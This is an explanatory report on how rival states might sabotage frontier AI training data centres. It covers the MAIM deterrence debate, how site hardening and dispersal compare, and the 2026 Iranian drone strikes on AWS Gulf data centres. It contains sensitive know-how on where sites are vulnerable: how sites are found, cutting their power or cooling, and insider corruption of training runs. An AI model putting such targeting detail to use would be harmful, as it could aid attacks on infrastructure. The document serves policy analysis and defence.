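# Hardening and dispersing AI data centres against sabotage by states

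## Training sites and the ways a state could sabotage them

Companies train the most capable AI models in a small number of very large data centres, most of them in the United States. These buildings hold much of what a country needs to lead in AI, so strategists have begun to ask whether a rival state might damage them to slow that country down. The rival could use a hacker or a bribed employee to corrupt a training run, or it could hit the data centre with a missile.

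Some people who want one country to keep its lead acknowledge this danger but argue that the country can guard its sites more closely, spread the work over many places, put the machines underground or shoot down incoming weapons. They claim that some attacks would still get through, but that attacking would no longer be worth the trouble. Whether they are right depends on what a training site contains, how long each part takes to replace, and what the attacker wants.

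### The parts of a site

A frontier training site is a data centre, or a group of them, where a company trains its most capable models. It houses compute, meaning both the specialised chips and the work they can do. During training, the system reads text in small pieces, predicts the next piece, checks the prediction and adjusts the model, and it repeats this cycle trillions of times. One chip could not do all this, so hundreds of thousands work on the same model and constantly exchange results.

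Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes how the company designed its Fairwater site in Wisconsin for training AI models. The site has three buildings on 315 acres. Each rack holds 72 chips that act as one processor, and a single network connects all the racks. The designers put the racks on two floors to shorten the distances between them, because distance slows the exchange of data. If the network or the data supply falls behind, the whole machine slows. By contrast, an ordinary cloud data centre runs many small, unrelated jobs, and most carry on when one fails.

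The rest of the site supplies the chips with power, cooling and data connections. A substation takes high-voltage electricity from the grid, and its transformers step the voltage down. Some sites also burn gas in their own turbines, as OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, does in its first phase, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Diesel generators provide backup power, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that their capacity sometimes falls well short of peak demand, more often at the largest sites. Each rack gives off too much heat for air to carry away, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which chillers or cooling towers outside the building cool. Fibre-optic lines connect the halls to storage and to other sites.

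A state could also sabotage a site through the people who work there. Operators have daily access to the machines, and construction brings in thousands of workers from many firms (about 3,000 at Abilene in July 2025). Epoch AI's researchers doubt that anyone can vet them all.

The chips at a training site need constant electricity and cooling, so interrupting either one can stop the site without damaging any chips.

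### Size and concentration in late 2026

The largest sites draw as much electricity as a city. These five are the largest in Epoch AI's public database, based on its figures for 23 November 2026. The compute column gives the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would match each site's peak performance.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment (megawatts) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
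|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to the figures in the power column. With these included, Abilene also draws about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and thinks four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

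The ranking changes quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach about 2,263 megawatts by 2028.

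If power is a fair stand-in for compute, the five sites in the table hold something like an eighth of the world's AI compute, which is a lot for five campuses but leaves most of the world's chips elsewhere. The five account for 4.4 of the 15.7 gigawatts in Epoch AI's database, or 28 percent. The database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a wide margin of error (30 to 79 percent).

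AI computing power is much more concentrated by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent. Chinese sites are also smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that site, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, under 6 percent of the latest figure for Colossus 2. The United States, which has the strongest position in AI, therefore also has the most to lose from the sabotage of a single site.

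### Easy to find, slow to replace

A training site is nearly impossible to hide. Its cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, usually beside rows of generators and a substation, and together these distinguish it from a warehouse. Epoch AI's researchers find sites using commercial satellite images and public building and air-quality permits. A major power has spies and better satellites. Amazon's standard buildings are one exception because they show no obvious cooling from above, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as chips run hotter.

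A data centre's location is easier to learn than what it is being used for. Companies rent sites from one another on terms they often keep secret, and a site may run many jobs at once, so knowing where the chips are isn't enough to identify which building is training the model a rival fears. This uncertainty gives the defender some cover at no cost, and it also makes an attacker more likely to hit the wrong target.

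Replacing a destroyed data centre can take years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the sites it followed took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from groundbreaking to a gigawatt. A gigawatt of computing equipment and its buildings costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. An owner with the money would still have to wait for electrical parts. A 2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reported by Power Magazine, found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect generators to the grid. By May 2026, analysts at PwC put the longest waits for high-capacity units at four years, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

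These figures are for customers waiting their turn in peacetime. A government that treated a wrecked site as an emergency could presumably move it to the front of the queue. xAI reportedly built the first Colossus in 122 days after being told it would take two years. Building that fast depends on finding chips and transformers that someone else was about to use.

### Why a state would do it, and how

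The fullest account of why a state might sabotage a rival's training sites is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former head of Google Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It starts from a monopoly bid, an attempt by one state to gain decisive and lasting superiority through AI. The state's rivals would be at its mercy if it succeeded, and might not survive if it lost control of what it had built. Some would prefer to act before either happened.

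*Superintelligence Strategy* cites the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. The paper concludes that mutual threats of sabotage already restrain the great powers. This claim, known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is much disputed.

Other motives are more familiar from ordinary war. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, say that data centres attract adversaries who want to impose costs, signal resolve or disrupt military operations. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds economic rivalry as a motive, since a state might try to hold back a rival's industry, such as materials or biochemistry, where AI drives research.

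What counts as a successful attack depends on the attacker's motive. A government that wants to punish or frighten needs visible damage, which drones caused at data centres in the Gulf and in Russia in 2026. But if the aim is to stop a bid for an AI monopoly, the attack has to delay training, and visible damage doesn't help if the training run still finishes on schedule.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a state's options as a ladder of escalation. Espionage comes first, because an attacker must know what to aim at. Covert sabotage comes next, in which insiders or hackers do damage that the victim may not notice or be able to trace to anyone. Open cyberattacks on a site or its power supply follow, then kinetic attacks with drones, missiles or bombs. The top rung is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

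*AI Sovereignty* adds some routes outside the ladder, including interference with supply chains and propaganda that stirs up local anger at data centres and the power and water projects they need. That anger is already strong. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reported that someone had fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local project.

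Covert sabotage carries the least risk of retaliation. Training runs can disappoint even without interference, so a bad result need not arouse suspicion, but the attacker may also struggle to learn whether the sabotage worked. A missile strike leaves little doubt about the damage or who launched it. Vogt and Kollars expect sites on American or Chinese soil to have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks, because striking a great power's homeland is so dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary because quieter methods would work. Their argument depends on sabotage being easy, so it is worth testing against cases where someone tried to make it hard.

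### Four kinds of protection

Securing a site means keeping out spies, hackers and disloyal staff through vetting, access control, shielded rooms and well-defended networks. How strict this has to be depends on the threat, since a saboteur only has to get in, while a thief also has to get something out. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) borrows from the building rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where secrets are handled. Which of those rules it applies depends on whether the owner fears only theft of the model and its encryption keys, or sabotage as well.

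Dispersal spreads the computing over many distant sites, so that no single loss is decisive. It helps against bombs but much less against a hacker whose malicious code can travel over the fibre connecting the sites. It also means more gates to guard and more people to vet.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that burying AI data centres under rock or concrete can work. They estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long as an ordinary build and pushes the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling the machines and adding chips later become much harder, and a rival could sabotage the project during the extra years of digging. Hendrycks and colleagues are arguing that protection is futile, and they give no worked example for their estimates, but their list of difficulties is sound enough.

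Active defence uses interceptors, guns or jamming to stop incoming weapons. A company can do little of this by itself. US law treats drones as aircraft, and most data centres have neither the equipment nor the legal authority to bring one down, according to Flashpoint, a security firm that sells advice on such threats.

Hardening spans these categories. It covers anything that helps a site survive an attack where it stands: reinforced walls, burial, tighter access, and redundancy, meaning spare equipment that takes over when something fails.

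How much of this protection an owner should provide depends on the attacker. Criminals and terrorists usually have one method and little time. A major power can spend years placing people inside a supplier, combine that with hacking, and use missiles if both fail. American nuclear regulation has long divided responsibility for protection between owners and the state. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactor owners to guard against sabotage, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) recounts the debate in Congress since the attacks of September 2001 over how strict those rules should be. But under the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), owners need not design a plant to withstand attack by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person".

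AI companies have no such rule, but they face the same division of labour. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of AI models from Security Level 1 to Security Level 5 (SL5), and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that companies will need help from their country's intelligence agencies at SL5. A site's fence, guards and good record against burglars are therefore weak evidence of how it would fare if a great power tried to sabotage it.

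### When sabotage stops being worthwhile

No one can make a gigawatt site indestructible, so people who favour protection rely on deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed rather than by threatening punishment. Sabotage becomes impractical when the delay it causes is too small or uncertain, or takes too many resources to achieve. Delay here means the extra time before the project reaches its goal, which can be far shorter than the time needed to repair the building. If a hall takes two years to rebuild but the company can move the work to other chips in a month, the project is delayed by one month.

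Epoch AI's figures give a rough illustration. If the largest site in the table disappeared, the largest remaining site would have 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or 69 percent of the lost site's 1,475,000. With the record doubling every seven months, the gap equals a little under four months of growth. This estimate covers the loss to the country and assumes a single strike. The company that owned the lost site could lose far more, because the largest remaining site belongs to a competitor, and a government would have to decide whether to make that competitor share it.

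Whether a four-month delay matters much depends on how far behind the attacker is. A rival three months behind could catch up in that time, but one two years behind would have started a war for very little. The attacker also has to guess the length of the delay in advance, without knowing how many spare chips the victim has or how fast it can reorganise.

Real attacks and fortifications are a better guide than such sums, even when the target was a power grid or a uranium plant. The important facts in each case are what the owner had protected, what failed anyway, how long recovery took, and how other states interpreted the protection. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of a fortified data centre could convince a rival that a monopoly bid had begun. This is a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. A rival that sees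 concrete and interceptors as part of a monopoly bid may decide to strike before they are finished.

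## The dispute over deterring AI monopoly by sabotage

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in TIME that countries should agree to halt the most advanced AI work and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". David Abecassis cites the proposal at the start of MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, his critique of the strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published in 2025. Yudkowsky imagined treaty members acting against a country outside the treaty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to sabotage each other's projects out of fear, with or without a treaty. They think a well-managed threat of sabotage could keep the peace.

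### Why exposed sites might keep the peace

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at nearly every mental task, could invent weapons faster than its rivals could answer them. It might even find a way around their nuclear deterrents. Rivals would have a motive for sabotage even if they expected the state to lose control of the superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which neither Cold War superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return, because a government that expects its rivals to sabotage its bid for a monopoly has little reason to begin one.

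Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely comparable to mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD a state threatens to retaliate for an attack, whereas under MAIM rivals act first, and they aim to break a project rather than to punish a country. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) see a closer parallel in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because the company loses its project whoever was responsible. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

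Deterrence by sabotage requires sabotage to be easier than protection, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that for now it is. They argue that data centres are difficult to bury and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a well-funded state to obtain their secrets. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company could otherwise spend on research, so a country would lose some of its lead by protecting it. Hendrycks and Khoja do not estimate how long any particular attack would delay a project, although their case depends on the delay being substantial.

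Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals escalate sabotage one step at a time, so that the builder can see how alarmed they are and stop. They want governments to explain the steps to one another in advance, to put data centres far from cities, and to give rivals some means of checking what goes on inside the data centres. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war, which would also make it easier for a hostile government to order. An owner who took this advice would be choosing a site partly to suit a possible attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this because they think both countries are safer when each can stop the other's AI project without killing many people.

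### Terrorists before superpowers

Hendrycks released the paper with a commentary on how much security AI companies need. He argued that they should protect their models against terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees before trying to keep out a superpower. On RAND's scale, that means reaching SL3 or SL4 and treating SL5 as much less urgent. He reasoned that great powers have many ways to deter each other, but nobody can reliably deter terrorist groups, so the only safe course is to keep such groups from getting the technology.

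Hendrycks also thought that keeping out a superpower would require great sacrifices. Many researchers at American AI companies have backgrounds and relatives in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance, so excluding them would slow the companies down. Hardening the buildings would add further expense. He was arguing against an "AI Manhattan Project", a government crash programme to build superintelligence, whose data centres he expected rivals to find and attack easily.

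Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives a further reason to stop short of SL5. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he argues that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want companies to forgo SL5, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and disrupt it by hacking. A government that can stop a project with a cyberattack has less need to use missiles. One defender of MAIM, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, counted even the theft of a model as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

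If that is right, better protection against theft could make a physical attack more likely, because a rival that can copy the leader's model has little reason to bomb the data centre where the leader trained it.

But a company can't easily protect its models from terrorists while leaving them exposed to foreign governments. Vetting staff and limiting who may copy a model will stop foreign agents as well as criminals, at least up to a point. A state that steals a model might also guard it badly, and terrorists could then get it. Hendrycks's ranking is more convincing as a reason to deal with the more common and manageable threats first than as a reason to leave models exposed to a superpower.

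### Who wants to protect the sites

Some people want to protect training sites because they want the United States to win the race to superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for beating China in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He also wanted AI companies to secure their secrets with the government's help, because he thought Chinese spies could otherwise steal them easily.

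In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, examine the physical security, chip and software supply chains, energy, staffing, ownership and funding of a national project. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they warn that relatively cheap attacks could disable the leading data centres for months, and that sites under construction in 2025, including OpenAI's Stargate, probably had the same weaknesses. Edouard Harris feared that owners would be unable to bring dozens of sites up to the necessary standard after building them.

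The warning comes from a firm that advises on security and so has some interest in alarming people. But if Harris is right about retrofitting, sites have to be designed with protection from the start, and the largest American ones are already running. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to win the race first and protect the sites later.

The American Security Project, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to keep its technological advantage, took a similar position in *Securing the Stack*. The paper treats uninterrupted computing as a national security priority because a failure at a data centre could spread to other vital systems.

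These advocates explain why a country might need protection, which is a separate question from whether protection would discourage a great power from sabotage. Some of the most detailed arguments that it might do so come from people who simply doubt that MAIM works. Peter Wildeford and Delaney set aside whether the strategy is desirable and ask whether governments would behave as it predicts. Abecassis wants to stop the most advanced AI development altogether, and he criticises MAIM because he thinks its threats are too weak to do that.

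### Why sabotage might only slow a project

Wildeford and Delaney compare an attack on an AI project with a nuclear strike. Radar and satellites would show a missile launch in time for the victim to retaliate, the victim would know who had fired, and its own missiles would almost certainly get through. A government that sabotages an AI project can't count on anything like this. The company may rebuild the data centre or move training to another one. Computing may become easier to spread over many places, and a determined government could put military AI underground. China might also decide against sabotage because it saw American dominance as a smaller risk than nuclear war. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

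Wildeford and Delaney then describe what the United States could do if it rejected MAIM. It could commit itself in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI development, and make it hard for China to judge how far the work had progressed or where to strike. They call this risky and stop short of recommending it, but they doubt that it is clearly riskier than MAIM without agreed rules, and it would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory.

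Abecassis explains why an attack might fall short. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering before the run ended and could go back to an earlier saved copy. Malicious code can destroy equipment, as Stuxnet did in Iran, but Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are of several kinds and belong to several companies, which would make it harder to damage most of them before someone noticed and cut the power. It would also be hard to hit most of the chips with missiles or drones, and a state that used them would have to accept the consequences of an open attack.

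He also reports on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act as governments and companies. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, but both kept going at a slower pace. He had yet to see espionage, hacking or even missile strikes halt development. The exercises are weak evidence about damage, because players have no special knowledge of how long a real data centre takes to repair. They are better evidence that people tend to carry on after losing some time.

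Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a related objection in March 2025, soon after the MAIM paper appeared. As Mazarr recounts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also thought the threat of sabotage gave a government little reason to stop its project, because it would lose roughly as much by stopping as by being sabotaged.

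Epoch AI's figures for the five largest American sites give the sceptics some support. By the rough measure used earlier, losing the largest site would set the country back a little under four months, losing the two largest about six months, and losing the three largest about six and a half. A fourth strike would add almost no delay, because the fourth and fifth sites are nearly the same size. Each strike would add less delay than the one before, while the danger of war kept rising.

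The calculation favours the defender because it assumes that growth would continue at its previous pace. An attacker that targeted chip supplies instead of buildings could slow that growth, and dispersing data centres would not prevent this.

The case for protection also rests on secrecy. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires states to observe each other's progress, and that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Delaney adds that the United States could increase its computing power and the size of its training runs in small steps, so that no single step gave China an obvious reason to attack.

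### The answer from Hendrycks and Khoja

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics are mostly describing the dangers of the race itself. They argue that states would spy on each other, misjudge what they saw and consider attacking even if nobody had ever proposed MAIM, and that agreed steps and inspections would at least make a mistake less likely. They also reject the demand for a precise threshold. They point out that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, yet no one has taken the grid down.

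On protection, they consider a country that races for superintelligence at any cost. They argue that its rivals would escalate gradually, and that the country would have to spend heavily on hardening its project even if the rivals never carried out their worst threats. This would take money and effort away from research, so the threat would slow the race without a serious attack. If the country kept hardening and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of hostile intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

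This argument is stronger than the claim that nobody can protect a data centre, because it allows for a hardened project that survives. Its weakness is in those next steps. If the site is hard to damage, rivals have to hit something else, as Abecassis had predicted they would. He argued that MAIM begins as deterrence by denial, in which rivals threaten only the project, but that denial would probably do no more than delay it. Governments would then fall back on threatening wider punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which are much more likely to lead to war.

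A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepted that sites might not stay vulnerable, because training might need less centralised computing or governments might harden the buildings. The commenter thought that states that valued stability should then agree to keep their computing centralised anyway.

Mueller thinks it would be difficult, physically as well as politically, to make the American AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China. In his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he notes that the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private firms.

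Mueller's argument does not straightforwardly support hardening, though. A country pays for most protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed, so partial protection may be worth little. He also points out that an attack unlikely to succeed is still worth trying if the attacker spends and risks almost nothing. That is never true of a missile strike on another great power, but it is true of some attacks on an AI project. Thick walls might deter a missile strike but would not stop hacking.

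A country that is losing the AI race might accept the loss of its own AI industry to destroy its rival's, so a threat to retaliate in kind may not deter it from sabotage. A threat of harsher retaliation is less credible, and any threat of retaliation is weak against a saboteur that expects not to be identified.

Delaney and Wildeford argued that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. Delaney later estimated a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent.

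These figures are one researcher's judgements, and their product means little more than "unlikely but quite possible". Delaney bases the middle figure on his view that a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons, because computing is still concentrated and protecting it would take a long time. He is more doubtful that China would be frightened enough to try and that the United States would yield, and neither depends much on how well data centres are fortified.

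### Resilience without a race

In 2026 Mazarr proposed a fuller alternative, Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, closely monitor each other's progress, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. They would also make their AI industries too tough to disable, through measures such as hiding and dispersing sites, active defence, hardening and redundancy. An advocate of American dominance might choose the same measures, but Mazarr wants them so that neither country needs to fear a sudden attack.

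He argues that nuclear peace during the Cold War depended on each side knowing that it could not destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, and that MAIM does the opposite by making the first strike part of the system. The analogy is flawed because a missile in a protected silo lets a country answer an attack, but a protected data centre also lets it finish building the AI its rival fears. The rival may therefore find the protection alarming.

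Mazarr replies that superintelligence will come in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and that many of its benefits will take years to put to use. No single moment would therefore give one country permanent superiority. If he is right, a rival would gain little from a desperate attack on a data centre. But if an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, a rival would have strong reason to act before the data centres were hardened. The two sides disagree about hardening partly because they disagree about how fast AI will change the balance of power.

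Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which RAND published in April 2026. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their stated aim is for the country to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it. So a government could protect its data centres without seeking a monopoly, although it would still have to persuade its rivals that it was not seeking one.

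### The facts in dispute

The dispute is partly about values. Hendrycks would oppose a heavily fortified race even if the fortifications worked, and Abecassis would oppose the race itself. But the two sides also make different factual claims about buildings, chips and governments, and there is evidence on many of these claims. The answers affect deterrence only once governments believe them. Mueller argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that leaders' expectations about AI affect stability more than the true state of the technology does.

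| Question | Defenders of MAIM | Sceptics | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an owner protect a gigawatt site at a bearable cost? | The sites are too big and hot to bury easily, and protection slows the project. | A determined government could harden, bury or defend them. | Data centres in the Gulf and Russia, Ukraine's power grid, Iran's buried enrichment plants |
| Can a company train one model across distant sites? | Leading projects still need large, concentrated sites. | Companies may come to need central sites less. | Microsoft's Fairwater network |
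| How much delay does an attack cause? | Enough to restrain a government, especially if rivals also block chip supplies. | Companies restart, rebuild or move, so the project slows but continues. | A 2026 model of strikes on chips |
| Can hackers and insiders do lasting damage? | Security is lax, and fixing it would cost a country some of its lead. | Developers would notice tampering and return to a saved copy. | Designs for SL5 |
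| Can rivals tell when a project becomes dangerous? | A recursion would take months or more, and spies would notice. | Progress is gradual and hard to observe from outside. | What satellites and public records reveal about today's sites |
| Do rivals treat protection as a threat? | Heavy hardening looks like a monopoly bid. | Most protection gives a country little power to attack anyone. | The long quarrel over missile defence |

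## Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres and the Abu Dhabi redesign

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Gulf data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet. The Stack, a technology news site, thought this was apparently the first physical attack on a data centre run by one of the biggest cloud companies. The three sites ran apps, databases and websites for banks, delivery firms and other customers, and none was a frontier training site. But AWS had given them backup generators, duplicate equipment and partner sites nearby, so the strikes tested the precautions that a careful owner takes in peacetime.

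### Two days in March

The war had begun in February with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, which retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. At about 16:30 local time on 1 March, "objects" struck an AWS site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), causing sparks and a fire, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). Firefighters shut off the building's power and its generators, according to an AWS notice preserved in Pingoru's outage log, *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Backup generators cannot keep a site running when a fire requires all its power to be shut off.

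By the next morning a second UAE site had lost power, and AWS customers could not start new servers anywhere in the country. Just before 9 a.m. local time, AWS also reported errors at a site in Bahrain, which it soon blamed on a "localized power issue". According to Pingoru, which logged the company's repair estimates through the day, they went from many hours to at least a day. By that night AWS had no new estimate.

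About 36 hours after the first strike, AWS announced that drones had directly hit two of its buildings in the UAE and that a drone had come down close to a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and disrupted the power supply, and in some cases the water used to put out fires did further damage (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility. According to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), its reason was Amazon's support for the US military.

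In Bahrain, the drone missed the building but still put it out of action. AWS said the repairs involved the cooling and power systems as well as the building. Shooting down a drone right beside a data centre might therefore fail to protect it. AWS's notices don't include how many drones Iran launched at the sites or how many the Gulf states shot down, so readers can't judge from them how well the air defences performed.

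### What an availability zone is for

AWS had planned for the loss of a building. It groups its data centres into regions, each covering one geographic area, and divides each region into availability zones. AWS's *Availability Zones* defines a zone as one or more data centres with their own power supply and network connections. Zones in the same region do not share generators or cooling equipment, and AWS tries to feed them from separate substations. The UAE and Bahrain regions have three zones each, and the strikes in the UAE knocked out two of its three.

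Zones lie up to 60 miles (about 100 kilometres) apart, far enough that a single fire or flood should not reach two of them but close enough for a customer to keep identical data in both. A bank's system can write a payment to two zones before confirming it, which adds only a few thousandths of a second. The delay would be far longer between continents, so companies that copy data that far usually do it shortly after confirming the transaction, and many don't do it at all.

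AWS lists the events that should never affect two zones at once: power cuts, loss of water, severed fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. Apart from the occasional deliberate fire or cut cable, these are accidents and natural disasters, and an accident in one place does not usually make one 60 miles away more likely.

If each zone has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in any given week, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that two particular zones fail in the same week is one in a million. If the failure instead comes from an enemy who has an even chance of hitting the second zone after hitting the first, the chance of losing both rises to one in 2,000. That is 500 times as high, although neither building is any weaker. These figures are invented, but the effect is general. Sixty miles of separation also gives little protection, because a drone that has crossed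 the Gulf can usually fly a bit further.

The zones also depended on each other's software. webhosting.today (2026) explains that AWS built its main storage service to withstand the loss of one zone. The second strike took the UAE region past that limit. The third zone kept running, but some of its services faltered because they relied on the two damaged zones. Tom's Hardware noted that the whole design covers the failure of one zone but not a coordinated attack on several. Many customers had planned to switch to another zone in the same region if theirs failed, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes how those plans failed when two zones were lost.

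### Six months of recovery

In the first days, while also working on its buildings, AWS changed its storage service so that it could run with fewer availability zones and gave priority to the tools customers needed to copy their data out. It also urged all customers with workloads in the Middle East to move them to another part of the world.

Alkira, a networking company that used the region, reported trouble in a second Bahrain zone on 24 March (*Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region*, 2026), although AWS dates the disruption to April. Losing the second zone took the whole region offline. AWS told customers that recovery would take several months, in a notice that MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* dates to 30 April. It also suspended billing in both regions. Pingoru's log marks the outages as resolved on 21 April, after about 50 days, but AWS's later notices contradict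 it.

On 15 September AWS gave up on restoring data that customers had kept only in one particular UAE zone or only in the Bahrain region, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). The Bahrain loss is more serious for anyone relying on spare sites, because AWS said the damage there exceeded what even its multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A customer in Bahrain who had followed the usual advice and kept copies in two zones could lose everything, just like one who had kept a single copy.

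Six and a half months after the first strike, AWS had not fully restored either region. It was replacing the damaged UAE equipment and promised an update in the coming months, with one on Bahrain to follow in early 2027. By September it was also trying to recover resources in the third UAE zone, which it had described in March as working normally.

Customers with copies elsewhere did much better. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, moved its website to another AWS region and filled in the missing data by hand from its own computers. It reported that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery company Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay were running again, while the app and contact centre of Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank were still down. Similar services in the same country recovered at different speeds, probably largely because of what each company had prepared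 before the war.

Kong, a software company, had its Middle East service running in a new region by 3 March, less than two days after the first strike, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). A few features still weren't working.

Customers in Bahrain also had some luck with timing. AWS began telling them to leave when the first zone failed, and most did so before the second failed weeks later. According to MongoDB, whose database service many companies run on AWS, the rest could not move their databases out or restore them from backups held in the region, because the systems for doing so were also down. If Iran had hit both zones on the same morning, the customers who left in March would have had no warning.

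An AI company could copy only part of this recovery. A saved copy of a half-trained model is small enough to store on several continents, so a drone strike need only set training back to the last save. But the Gulf customers also needed somewhere to run their software, and AWS had room for them among its more than 100 zones worldwide. A company that lost a gigawatt site would need hundreds of thousands of replacement chips, which others would already be using. Justin Copie, who runs a firm that builds on AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is.

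The strikes are therefore good evidence that distant copies protect data and that a damaged building can stay out of service for more than half a year. They are much weaker evidence about how long an attack would delay a training run, because none of the AWS customers known to have lost service was training a frontier model there.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

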